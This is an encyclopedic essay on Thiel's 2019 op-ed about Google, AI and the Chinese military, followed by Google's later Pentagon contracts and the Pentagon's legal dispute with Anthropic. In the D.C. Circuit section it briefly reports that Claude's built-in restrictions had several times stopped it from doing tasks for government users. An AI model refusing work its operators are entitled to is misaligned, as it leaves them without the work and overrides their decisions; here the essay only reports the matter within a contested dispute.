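# Peter Thiel's 2019 op-ed "Good for Google, Bad for America" and the case that AI is a military technology

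## What Thiel argued and the events behind it

On 1 August 2019 the New York Times published "Good for Google, Bad for America", an opinion article by the American investor Peter Thiel. He argued that artificial intelligence is a military technology, and that Google had helped a rival power by opening an AI laboratory in Beijing while ending an AI contract with the Pentagon. The short, polemical article did not separate several questions that people in AI policy still debate: whether AI research done in China reaches the Chinese military, what an AI company owes its own country's government, and how far it makes sense to treat AI as a weapon in a race between states.

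Thiel co-founded PayPal and then Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, whose board he chairs. He was also an early investor in Facebook and in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. When the op-ed appeared, he was a director of Facebook, a Google competitor. The Times did not mention this, an omission Gizmodo criticized in *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant*. Axios' *Thiel's Google charge opens new line of attack on tech* (2019) described him as Silicon Valley's highest-profile supporter of President Donald Trump.

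### Google, Beijing and the Pentagon, 2017–2019

Both halves of Thiel's complaint go back to 2017. On 13 December 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google AI, announced the Google AI China Center, a small team in Beijing that would do basic research, publish it, and help to pay for conferences and workshops. In *Opening the Google AI China Center*, Li (2017) gave talent as the reason. She wrote that Chinese authors had contributed 43 per cent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015, and that Chinese researchers made up most of the teams that had recently won ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition contest. "I believe AI and its benefits have no borders," she wrote, adding that a breakthrough in Beijing could improve lives everywhere, just as one in Silicon Valley could. She did not mention the Chinese government or its armed forces.

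The contract with the Pentagon was part of Project Maven. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had set up the programme on 26 April 2017 in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it he complained that his department had so far taken only "tentative steps" towards using machine learning. American drones in the campaign against Islamic State were recording more video than analysts could cope with, so he gave the team the narrow first job of supplying computer-vision software that would find objects in the footage, classify them and alert a human.

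In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said the system would start with 38 classes of object and that he hoped it would let one analyst do two or perhaps three times as much work. He said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". He also said that the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners, and that "we are in an AI arms race", by which he meant primarily a race among the big internet companies.

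Google became one of those partners in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had tried to conceal the contract by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, and that executives who played down the job as worth $9 million expected it to grow to $250 million a year. After the news broke in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel the project at once and that it publish and enforce a policy "stating that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

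On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her division that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". The staff had asked for more than this. The Intercept noted that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI contracts, and according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth billions of dollars.

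A third project, which had no military content, did much to make Google look compromised in China. The company had withdrawn its search engine from the mainland in 2010 in protest at censorship. On 1 August 2018, a year to the day before the op-ed, The Intercept revealed that Google was building a new one, code-named Project Dragonfly. It would blacklist terms and sites the Chinese government disliked, and Reisinger (2018), in *Is Google Planning a Censored Search Engine for China?*, gave websites promoting freedom and democracy as examples. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter against this too. "Our opposition to Dragonfly is not about China," they wrote, but about any technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable. In December The Intercept (2018) reported that a quarrel with Google's own privacy team had in effect ended the work. Google said publicly in March 2019 that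 nobody was working on Dragonfly, and Harding (2019), in *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, reports that a Google vice-president told a Senate committee in July that the company had terminated it.

By early 2019 Google had a research group in Beijing, a Pentagon contract about to lapse and an abandoned plan for censored search. Officials in Washington linked the research group to the Pentagon contract before Thiel did. On 14 March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American military officer, appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee with Patrick Shanahan, the acting secretary of defense. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that "at least indirectly" benefited the Chinese government, according to the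 transcript in his office's *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019). Shanahan rejected the word "refuse" and described "a lack of willingness". Dunford agreed that Google's work was "indirectly benefitting the Chinese military", then added, "It's more of a direct benefit". IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* quotes Trump as writing on Twitter soon afterwards that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S."

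Dunford explained his reasoning a week later in an interview, reported in Defense One's *'This is Not About Me and Google,' Says Dunford* (2019). He said that a company doing business in China must typically host a Communist Party cell, and that the company's intellectual property will reach the military through that cell. He called the separation of Party, government and army "a distinction without a difference". He did not claim that Google had a contract with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Party. The Daily Beast asked Google whether its Beijing centre had such a cell and got no reply.

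Shanahan had described another route at the hearing, saying that technology in China passes from the civil world to the military world through "a direct pipeline", on top of the theft of American technology. He was describing military-civil fusion, China's strategy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology. An American official, in New Paradigms Forum's *Bureaucracy and Counterstrategy*, defines it as a system-wide effort to erase the barriers between the two sectors, so that technology moves quickly to wherever it will add most to China's power. Thiel would also rely on this strategy in his argument, which he called "civil-military fusion".

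### The speech of 14 July 2019

Thiel first made his case against Google in a keynote address at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a new gathering for conservatives who put the nation ahead of free markets. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Peter Thiel urges US probe of Google's 'seemingly treasonous' acts*, he also praised Trump's 25 per cent tariff on Chinese goods as "a floor and not a ceiling" and proposed ending the tax-exempt status of elite universities. In *Peter Thiel Explains the New 'National Conservatism'*, a hostile libertarian account, Doherty (2019) reports that Thiel wanted to judge every policy by whether it is good for the United States, and objects that he left out individual citizens and the human race.

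Thiel said that the kind of AI system DeepMind was developing should be considered a potential "military weapon". According to *Billionaire investor Peter Thiel takes aim at Google* in the South China Morning Post, he added that Silicon Valley had been "a lot more dishonest about that" than the nuclear physicists of the 1940s. He then asked Google three questions, which Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here's What He Doesn't Get* (2019) quotes in full.

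Thiel asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated "your Manhattan Project for AI", meaning DeepMind, and whether Google's senior managers believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the company. He then asked whether that belief explained "the seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military" and not with the American one. With this last question he suggested a motive. Managers who expect spies to steal their technology anyway may conclude that they lose nothing by supplying it openly and might as well have the business. Thiel called this bad, short-term reasoning. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to put the questions to Google "in a not excessively gentle manner".

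The Federalist's *Peter Thiel Calls For Google To Be Investigated For Treason* (2019), written by a sympathetic audience member, gives a simpler version of the argument, which is that Google turned down the Pentagon but was willing to help China censor the internet, and someone should ask why. Thiel repeated the charges on Fox News the next evening. Google denied them, and Axios observed that neither Thiel nor anyone else had offered evidence. Government Executive pointed out that DeepMind had no part in Project Maven and worked for neither the American nor the Chinese military.

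On 18 July Ash Carter, who had been secretary of defense under President Barack Obama, discussed the accusation from Thiel's speech on CNBC. He said that Google had made a "mistake" in dropping the Pentagon's AI work and that somebody working in China cannot know whether a project is for the military, but he did not call the company treasonous. "There is a duty to this country," The Washington Times (2019) quotes him as saying. "We're in debt to the society that we live in." Two weeks later Thiel cited Carter's remark about working in China in support of the op-ed.

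### From treason to naïvety

The op-ed makes a more careful charge than the speech. Thiel no longer mentions treason or infiltration by Chinese spies, and he does not call for an FBI investigation. He writes that "naïve" is the most charitable word for Google's two decisions. *Peter Thiel just cranked up his attack on Google's 'naive' relationship with China* (2019) reported that word alongside his earlier accusation of treason on the day the op-ed appeared.

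Thiel changed his factual claim as well as his tone. In July he had spoken of a decision by Google "to work with the Chinese military", which would need proof from inside the company. In August he relied instead on the claim that the PLA can have any research done in China. If that is right, Google's intentions and its lack of a contract with the PLA hardly matter, and no one needs to find a spy. He could make this argument from material that was already public: Li's announcement, Google's decision on Maven and the constitution of the Chinese Communist Party.

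### The argument of the op-ed

Thiel opens by recalling that in 2010, when he was one of DeepMind's first investors, its co-founder Demis Hassabis described the company as a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Thiel thought the phrase was grandiose at the time. He now thinks he should have heard it as a warning, because governments abroad took it literally. By 2019 DeepMind was, in his words, the "crown jewel" of Google's AI effort.

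Thiel plays down AI's power rather than claiming that it will match the bomb's. He dismisses DeepMind's declared aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. "Forget the sci-fi fantasy," he writes, in a passage that the Washington Examiner's *Peter Thiel blames Silicon Valley elitism for Google's AI work with China* quotes; the power of "actually existing A.I." lies in "relatively mundane tasks like computer vision and data analysis". He also dismisses stories that set a single, monolithic AI against all of humanity. Those stories leave out the possibility that concerns him, which is that some people use AI against others.

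Leaving AGI out makes Thiel's argument stronger, because readers don't have to accept a forecast about superhuman machines to follow it. They need only accept that ordinary machine learning is useful in war. Thiel says an army can use it to gain an advantage in intelligence and to break through an enemy's defences in cyberwarfare, where he thinks the world is already living through "the equivalent of a multinational shooting war". He therefore predicts that generals will be the first users of the tools now being created, a prediction that Fox Business' *Peter Thiel* puts near the top of its report. This was plausible in 2019, since Maven, a computer-vision programme for extracting intelligence from video, was already two years old.

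Thiel then concedes that machine learning also has civilian uses and calls AI a good example of a "dual-use" technology, the standard term for technology with both civilian and military uses. Lathes, satellites and nuclear reactors are all dual-use, and governments usually handle them by asking who is buying and for what purpose. But the op-ed's main argument rests on the unqualified claim that "A.I. is a military technology", and from there on Thiel reasons only from the military side.

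He does not explain how he gets from one description to the other. The best argument for it is probably that a civilian purpose does not prevent military use once the work is finished. Software that recognises objects in holiday photographs can be retrained to recognise vehicles in drone footage, and the researcher who wrote it does not control who adapts it. The main concern is then which armed forces can obtain the work, which depends a good deal on where it is done.

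Thiel writes that in 2017 Xi Jinping added the principle of civil-military fusion to the constitution of the Communist Party, which binds Party members and is separate from the state constitution. Thiel reads the principle as requiring that all research done in China be shared with the PLA. If he is right, the transfer is public, official policy, and his argument doesn't depend on Dunford's point about Party cells or Shanahan's about theft. Li's assurance that the Beijing centre would do only basic research would not help Google either, because the requirement would cover basic research too. The argument depends heavily on this reading of the Party constitution. If the Party only encourages sharing, or can demand it in particular cases, Thiel could claim that research done in China might reach the PLA, but not that it must.

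Thiel's last step is to consider the Beijing lab and the end of the Maven contract together. Google might have defended either decision alone. A pacifist company could turn down the Pentagon if it also kept its work away from other armies, and a company that believed in open science could run a lab in Beijing if it also sold to its own government. Thiel objects to the combination. If AI is useful to any army, and the PLA receives whatever researchers in China produce, then Google was helping a rival's army while withholding the same kind of help from its own country's. He also mocks Li's talk of benefits without borders as odd in a country whose Great Firewall blocks foreign websites.

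Thiel takes for granted that an American company owes its country some service, or at least owes it more than it owes a rival. Without that premise, the claim that Google's choices helped China more than the United States would describe their effects but would not be a reproach. Carter had stated the premise on CNBC and given a reason, that companies are in debt to the society they operate in. The Google employees who signed the Maven letter wrote instead of a "moral responsibility" for what their technology does, which they thought Google could not pass on to third parties. Their demand that Google never build warfare technology made no exception for American wars. Much of the disagreement over the op-ed is about what Google owes its country, which facts about China's laws or Google's laboratory cannot settle.

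### Silicon Valley, China policy and General Motors

In the rest of the op-ed, Thiel tries to explain how a company full of intelligent people could be so naïve. He says they live in a bubble. What Silicon Valley calls cosmopolitanism is really, he writes, an "extreme strain of parochialism", the outlook of people in a fortunate enclave who know little about the problems of other places and are not curious about them. Business Insider drew attention to the class resentment in this part of the article, where Thiel describes people who have done "exceedingly well for themselves" while others have fallen behind. Thiel directs the charge of incuriosity at Google's view of China in particular. In his account, Li could write that the science of AI has no borders because nobody around her had bothered to find out what the Communist Party openly says it wants from technology.

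Thiel then extends the blame from Google to half a century of American policy. In his view, the American elite has indulged China's leaders since 1971, the year of Henry Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing. For the first two decades this had a strategic purpose, because China was a counterweight to the Soviet Union, but the indulgence grew after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thiel points to the trade deficits that the United States then ran with China, and he counts Wall Street among those who benefited while much of the country did not. His praise for tariffs in July follows the same reasoning. On this view, Google is a late and fairly typical example of an American institution that profited from its dealings with China without regard for the harm to the country.

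The headline plays on an old slogan, that what is good for General Motors is good for America. People usually trace it to Charles Wilson, the carmaker's president, who said something close to it in 1953, shortly before he became secretary of defense, when senators asked whether he could put the country's interests ahead of the company's. People have since quoted the line mostly as an example of corporate arrogance. Thiel is partly nostalgic for it, because a company that talks this way at least admits that it has to reconcile its own good with the nation's. Google's leaders talk about the good of the world, and Thiel closes by suggesting that they do this to escape responsibility for the good of the country.

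## How Google, Washington and the press answered, and what Google did next

### The denials of July 2019

Most of the official answers to Thiel came in the two weeks after his speech of 14 July, before the op-ed appeared, so they addressed his earlier charges that Google was working for the Chinese military and had been infiltrated by Chinese spies.

Google had already said in March, after General Dunford's testimony, "We are not working with the Chinese military" (The Washington Times, 2019). On 16 July Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president for public policy, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked whether Google would alert the Senate at once if a foreign intelligence agency breached its software, data or management, and Bhatia said it would. Hawley then asked whether he was confident that Chinese intelligence had not infiltrated the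 company. Bhatia replied that Google saw "no evidence of that", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google exec denies accusations company has been infiltrated by China*. He also told Hawley that Google did little business in China, as The Independent's *Google finally says it will kill censored Chinese search engine Project Dragonfly* reports. Bhatia could speak only for what Google knew, since a company can fail to notice spies, but the burden of proof lay with Thiel.

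Trump took Thiel's side at first. He called Thiel "a great and brilliant guy" on Twitter hours before Bhatia testified, and promised that his administration would "take a look" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). On 24 July the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told CNBC that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no work with the Chinese government that raised concerns. According to The Daily Beast, Mnuchin also described Google's activity in China as "very minimal open-source work" and said the company was still working with the Defense Department. Hendel (2019) took this as the end of the matter in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump's 'treason' probe threat*, but Trump reopened it two days later. He tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns about Google and China, and that if there was a problem his administration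 would find it (The Hill, *Trump hints at investigating Google's China work over 'national security concerns'*, 2019).

Mnuchin's statement deserves some weight because the administration had no obvious wish to clear Google. It was fighting a trade war with China, and in March the president had accused the company of helping China's military. But the only step in the "diligence" that The Daily Beast describes is a conversation at the White House with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was not a neutral source. Government Executive also did not consider Mnuchin the most important adviser on technology, and pointed to Thiel's own connections. Thiel had given money to Hawley, who had investigated Google in 2017 as attorney general of Missouri, and Thiel's former chief of staff, Michael Kratsios, was the government's chief technology officer.

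Even if Google and Mnuchin were both telling the truth, their statements did not refute the op-ed, because Thiel's argument relied on the PLA's access to research, not on any dealings between the PLA and Google. Only Mnuchin's remark about scale bears on that access, since a very small programme of open research can reveal only a limited amount.

Some of Thiel's supporters had already attacked the distinction between working in China and working for its government. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, told CNBC that "everything in China is the government". By that reasoning, Google was in effect serving the state when it supported AI research at Chinese universities. The Los Angeles Times quoted both Lonsdale and the security analyst Elsa Kania, who called it an oversimplification to equate Chinese people and institutions with their government. The Washington Times columnist who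 quoted Google's denial wrote on the day of Mnuchin's interview and was not reassured. The columnist singled out projects in which Google developed technology jointly with Chinese partners, and wanted the president to make such cooperation a crime by emergency order. That goes well beyond anything in the op-ed, but it follows naturally from Thiel's premise, since criticizing one company is a mild response if all research in China reaches the PLA.

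### Thiel's interests

Many of the journalists who answered the op-ed wrote about its author. The note at the end of the article originally said only that Thiel "is an entrepreneur and investor". Readers objected in the comments that it omitted his seat on Facebook's board. Wolverton, in *Peter Thiel slammed Google in a scathing New York Times op-ed*, quotes the technology journalist Dan Frommer, who wrote that it "seems wild" for the Times to let Thiel attack Google without mentioning this. Gizmodo made the same complaint the day after publication. By 6:43 that evening the Times had rewritten the note to identify Thiel as a Facebook director and as a founder and the chairman of Palantir. The new note still left out his investment in Anduril, which supplies AI tools to the American military.

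Critics argued that these holdings gave Thiel a motive for attacking Google, which competed with Facebook for advertising and with Palantir in selling data-analysis tools to companies and governments. Jacinta Gonzalez of the advocacy group Mijente called the op-ed "a marketing pitch" to the Defense Department, and said that Thiel wanted to distract people from Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley* (2019), a column in the Times itself, also accused him of hypocrisy, calling it "rich" for him to lecture anyone on patriotism. Thiel had been an early backer of seasteading, a libertarian scheme for a floating city in international waters, and had become a citizen of New Zealand in 2011.

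These facts are a good reason not to take Thiel's word for things, and his word was all he offered for some claims, such as his hints about spies inside Google. But anyone can check whether Google opened a laboratory in Beijing, whether it let the Maven contract lapse and what the Party constitution says about research, and Thiel's shares in Palantir don't change the answers. Gizmodo disclosed that it had a grievance against Thiel, who had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company, Gawker Media. It was still right about the missing disclosure, and it conceded that Thiel was "not altogether wrong" about the dangers of doing business with China.

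Thiel's interests were also mixed. Facebook and Palantir stood to gain if Google lost its reputation in Washington, but if Google had taken his advice and returned to defence work, it would have competed with Palantir and Anduril for the same budgets. His conflict of interest may help explain why he attacked Google. It is much weaker evidence about whether research in Beijing helped the PLA, and it has no bearing on what a company owes its country.

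### May a company refuse its own government?

The Los Angeles Times summarized Thiel's view as being that the "patriotic" course for technology companies is to serve American military interests. The paper found several people who rejected this framing, including some who shared his worries about China.

Kara Frederick, an analyst at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security who had earlier worked on security at Facebook, said people need some recourse against what their government asks of them. "That's the most American thing I can think of," she said. The reasoning is that American companies can safely refuse their government and Chinese companies cannot, so calling an American company disloyal for refusing treats a strength of the American system as a fault. Jack Poulson, a researcher who had resigned from Google over Project Dragonfly, argued from individual conscience.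 "As a civilian, you have the right not to contribute to any weapons system," he said. He wanted engineers to demand full information about how their projects would affect human rights.

Thiel could have accepted Frederick's point and still blamed Google, because a company can have the right to refuse and still be wrong to do so. Her argument is stronger against his speech, in which he wanted the FBI and the CIA to question Google, than against the op-ed, in which he only criticized the company. Udemans reports that Thiel also defended his position on China in a later Fox News interview, calling it "unprecedented" for a company to turn down the American military while seeking closer ties with China. He said that even if Google was not working with the Chinese military, the technology it developed in China "gets handed on".

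This objection does not defeat Poulson's position, because he had opposed Google's plans in China as well as its work on weapons. It is harder for Google to answer, since the company had ended a Pentagon project and opened a laboratory in China. Frederick agreed with Thiel about the risk of working in China. She pointed out that under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, the government can order any organization to hand over technology in the name of national security. She thought American companies should reconsider their research partnerships there, but she did not conclude that they must work for the Pentagon. Huang Yasheng, who heads the China Lab at MIT's business school, thought companies should instead treat military-civil fusion as a given, put safeguards in place and keep collaborating, partly because a complete break would leave the United States with no influence over what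 China does.

Google in 2019 is better described as reluctant to work with the American military than as having refused to. Shanahan had declined to use the word "refused" in March, and Mnuchin said in July that the company was still working for the Defense Department. Google also kept competing for the JEDI cloud contract for some months after deciding to give up Maven. It withdrew in October 2018, saying among other things that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, writes that the Maven protest left the company wary of defence projects in general. Thiel could have made nearly the same complaint by calling Google reluctant.

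### Google leaves Beijing and returns to the Pentagon

Google has since reversed both choices Thiel objected to. It added a note to the top of Li's 2017 announcement, saying that it disbanded the small Beijing centre after two years and that "We do not conduct AI research in China." That would put the closure around the end of 2019, within months of the op-ed. The note gives no reason for the closure, and nothing on the public record shows that the op-ed caused it. By then Google had also heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, several senators and the president.

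Google took longer to return to military work. After the Maven protest, it had published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan reports that it removed that promise from its public website in February 2025. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

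In late April 2026 Google went further and agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks. The day after more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse such an arrangement, The Information reported that Google had signed, and that the deal allowed use for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) noted that this wording came from a single anonymous source and that Google had confirmed nothing. The Pentagon confirmed the deal, but not its terms, on 1 May, when it named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

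The known terms favour the government. Nolan reports that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Experts told her that these phrases place no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said that if a safeguard inside the model stops the government from doing something lawful, Google must remove it. He found the contract more permissive than OpenAI's, which seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, but he added that OpenAI had published only a small part of that contract. The government is therefore limited mostly by the law, which already allows American agencies to buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI systems analyse it.

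In 2018, about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations were enough to end Google's work on Maven. In 2026 the letter reached about a thousand signatures, and management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the American military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven gave Nolan two reasons for the difference. Layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power, and after 2018 Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organize. The company could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar language. These pressures explain the change of course better than Thiel's seven-year-old op-ed does, and there is no evidence that the op-ed contributed.

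Some employees left. One, a Google director, complained that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he reports that Demis Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner does not object to helping democracies "beat China", but he rejects the idea that this means giving in to every demand Trump makes. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She no longer believed that the technology would do more good than harm (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In the same week, the BBC spoke to several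 other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Google's managers had another argument for signing, that a company that held out might suffer for it. Their example was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Unlike Google in 2018, Anthropic wanted the Pentagon's business and had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

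In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write terms into its AI contracts allowing "any lawful use" of a company's AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. The government had previously reserved it for companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic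 at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

Anthropic argued in court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported in May. The designation goes further by barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon and damaging Anthropic's reputation with other customers.

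Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. A federal judge in California ruled in August that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In the judge's view, the Pentagon had punished the company for publicly criticizing the government's position in the negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

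On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one under a 2018 supply-chain security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the department thought its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority had some evidence for this fear, since restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides had quarrelled over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way abroad. On free speech, Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a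 contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The judges wrote that it was for the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

The different statutes explain only part of this split. The California judge thought the government was punishing a critic, while the majority in Washington thought it was acting as a customer protecting itself from a supplier that could alter the product. When Frederick defended the freedom to refuse as a strength of the American system in 2019, Google had lost a contract and received some public abuse for refusing. The Washington majority's reading still lets an AI company refuse, but it also lets the government then treat the company's product as a security risk throughout the military's supply chain.

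Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the ruling stands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

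## Does AI research done in China reach the Chinese military?

Military-civil fusion does not require all research done in China to be shared with the PLA, contrary to the op-ed's central factual claim that it "mandates" this. Civilian AI work in China does reach the PLA, but mostly because the PLA buys it, pays universities for it or downloads it. A laboratory like Google's adds less to what the PLA obtains than Thiel supposed.

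### What the Party constitution says

The Communist Party revised its constitution at its national congress in October 2017. The revised text mentions military-civil fusion in one sentence, which calls on the Party to implement seven strategies. Military-civil fusion is listed last, after strategies that include rejuvenating the country through science and education, revitalizing the countryside, and sustainable development. The sentence does not order anyone to give research to the army, just as it presumably does not oblige every Chinese company to revitalize the countryside.

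*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a CNAS policy brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, quotes this sentence and answers Thiel by name. Kania had objected in 2019 to equating Chinese institutions with their government. The brief concludes that "no such legal obligation" exists. The Party constitution binds only Party members, and the Party updates it every five years to record its current priorities. A laboratory director who belongs to the Party must support a national strategy, but the constitution doesn't require the director to deliver any particular piece of work.

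Kania and Laskai found no ordinary law that makes participation compulsory either. China's legislature put a law to promote military-civil fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by autumn 2018, but made little progress on it over the next two years. Meanwhile, Chinese experts complained that the strategy's weak legal standing was holding it back. They would have had little reason to complain if a binding duty to share all research had been in force since 2017.

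The claim nevertheless grew stronger as others repeated it. Fox Business, reporting on the op-ed, said that China had "passed a law" requiring researchers to share their work with the PLA. In October 2019 Vice-President Mike Pence said that companies in China, including foreign ones, must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Three months later Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". Pence and Pompeo did not necessarily get the idea from Thiel, since American officials had been warning about military-civil fusion before he did. But a line in a Party document was now being described as a statute with penalties, which Kania and Laskai could not find.

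They thought the mistake had harmful practical effects. A presidential order of May 2020 restricted visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in military-civil fusion, which it defined as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. That definition leaves out most of the strategy, which largely aims to get China's own companies and army to work together.

### What the Chinese state can demand

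Thiel's worry would apply even without a mandate to share all research, since a state that can obtain any particular piece when it wants it may be almost as troubling as one that collects everything. Several Chinese laws could support such demands. The National Defense Law of 1997 provides for action against people who refuse their defence obligations, and the National Security Law of 2015 gives every citizen and organization a duty to safeguard national security. Kara Frederick relied on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Kania and Laskai read these laws more narrowly than she did, as imposing vague duties to give unspecified help. They accept that officials could stretch the wording to cover military technology, but doubt that the laws would work well for that purpose.

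In an extreme case, the interpretation of the statutes may not matter much. In *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*, a shorter version of their argument published in Defense One, Kania and Laskai write that the party-state "needs no law" to make a company turn over technology. A Chinese company has no independent court to appeal to and cannot easily complain to the newspapers. They add that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

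They also give reasons to think that the state uses this power less often than it could. When regulators asked for user data, the ride-hailing company Didi stalled and then delivered it printed on paper. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. Coercion is also a poor way to build weapons, because most military systems contain tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot threaten every supplier into useful cooperation.

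This last point is less reassuring for AI than for fighter aircraft. A trained model is a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it without its makers' cooperation. The PLA would still need engineers and military data to adapt the model, but it could gain much more from a single forced handover than it would in aircraft manufacturing.

Universities are a more ordinary channel. According to CNAS, several hundred Chinese universities take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or have defence laboratories. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have worked for the armed forces for decades. Others are better known abroad for civilian science, such as Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of the world's leading centres of AI research, which also does classified military research. A foreign company that works with such a university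 may not know what else its partners are working on, which was Ash Carter's point about working in China.

### How much the PLA gets from civilian companies

Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies in China did defence work in 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. If fusion worked as Thiel described it, most Chinese technology companies would be contributing. Kania and Laskai, who report the estimates, describe a defence industry that large state-owned companies still dominate and that newcomers find hard to enter. A licence could cost as much as a million yuan, roughly $141,000, and take years to obtain. Companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the key licences. Google's Beijing centre therefore could not have become a regular PLA supplier even if Google had wanted it to, although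 the licensing rules did not prevent informal transfers.

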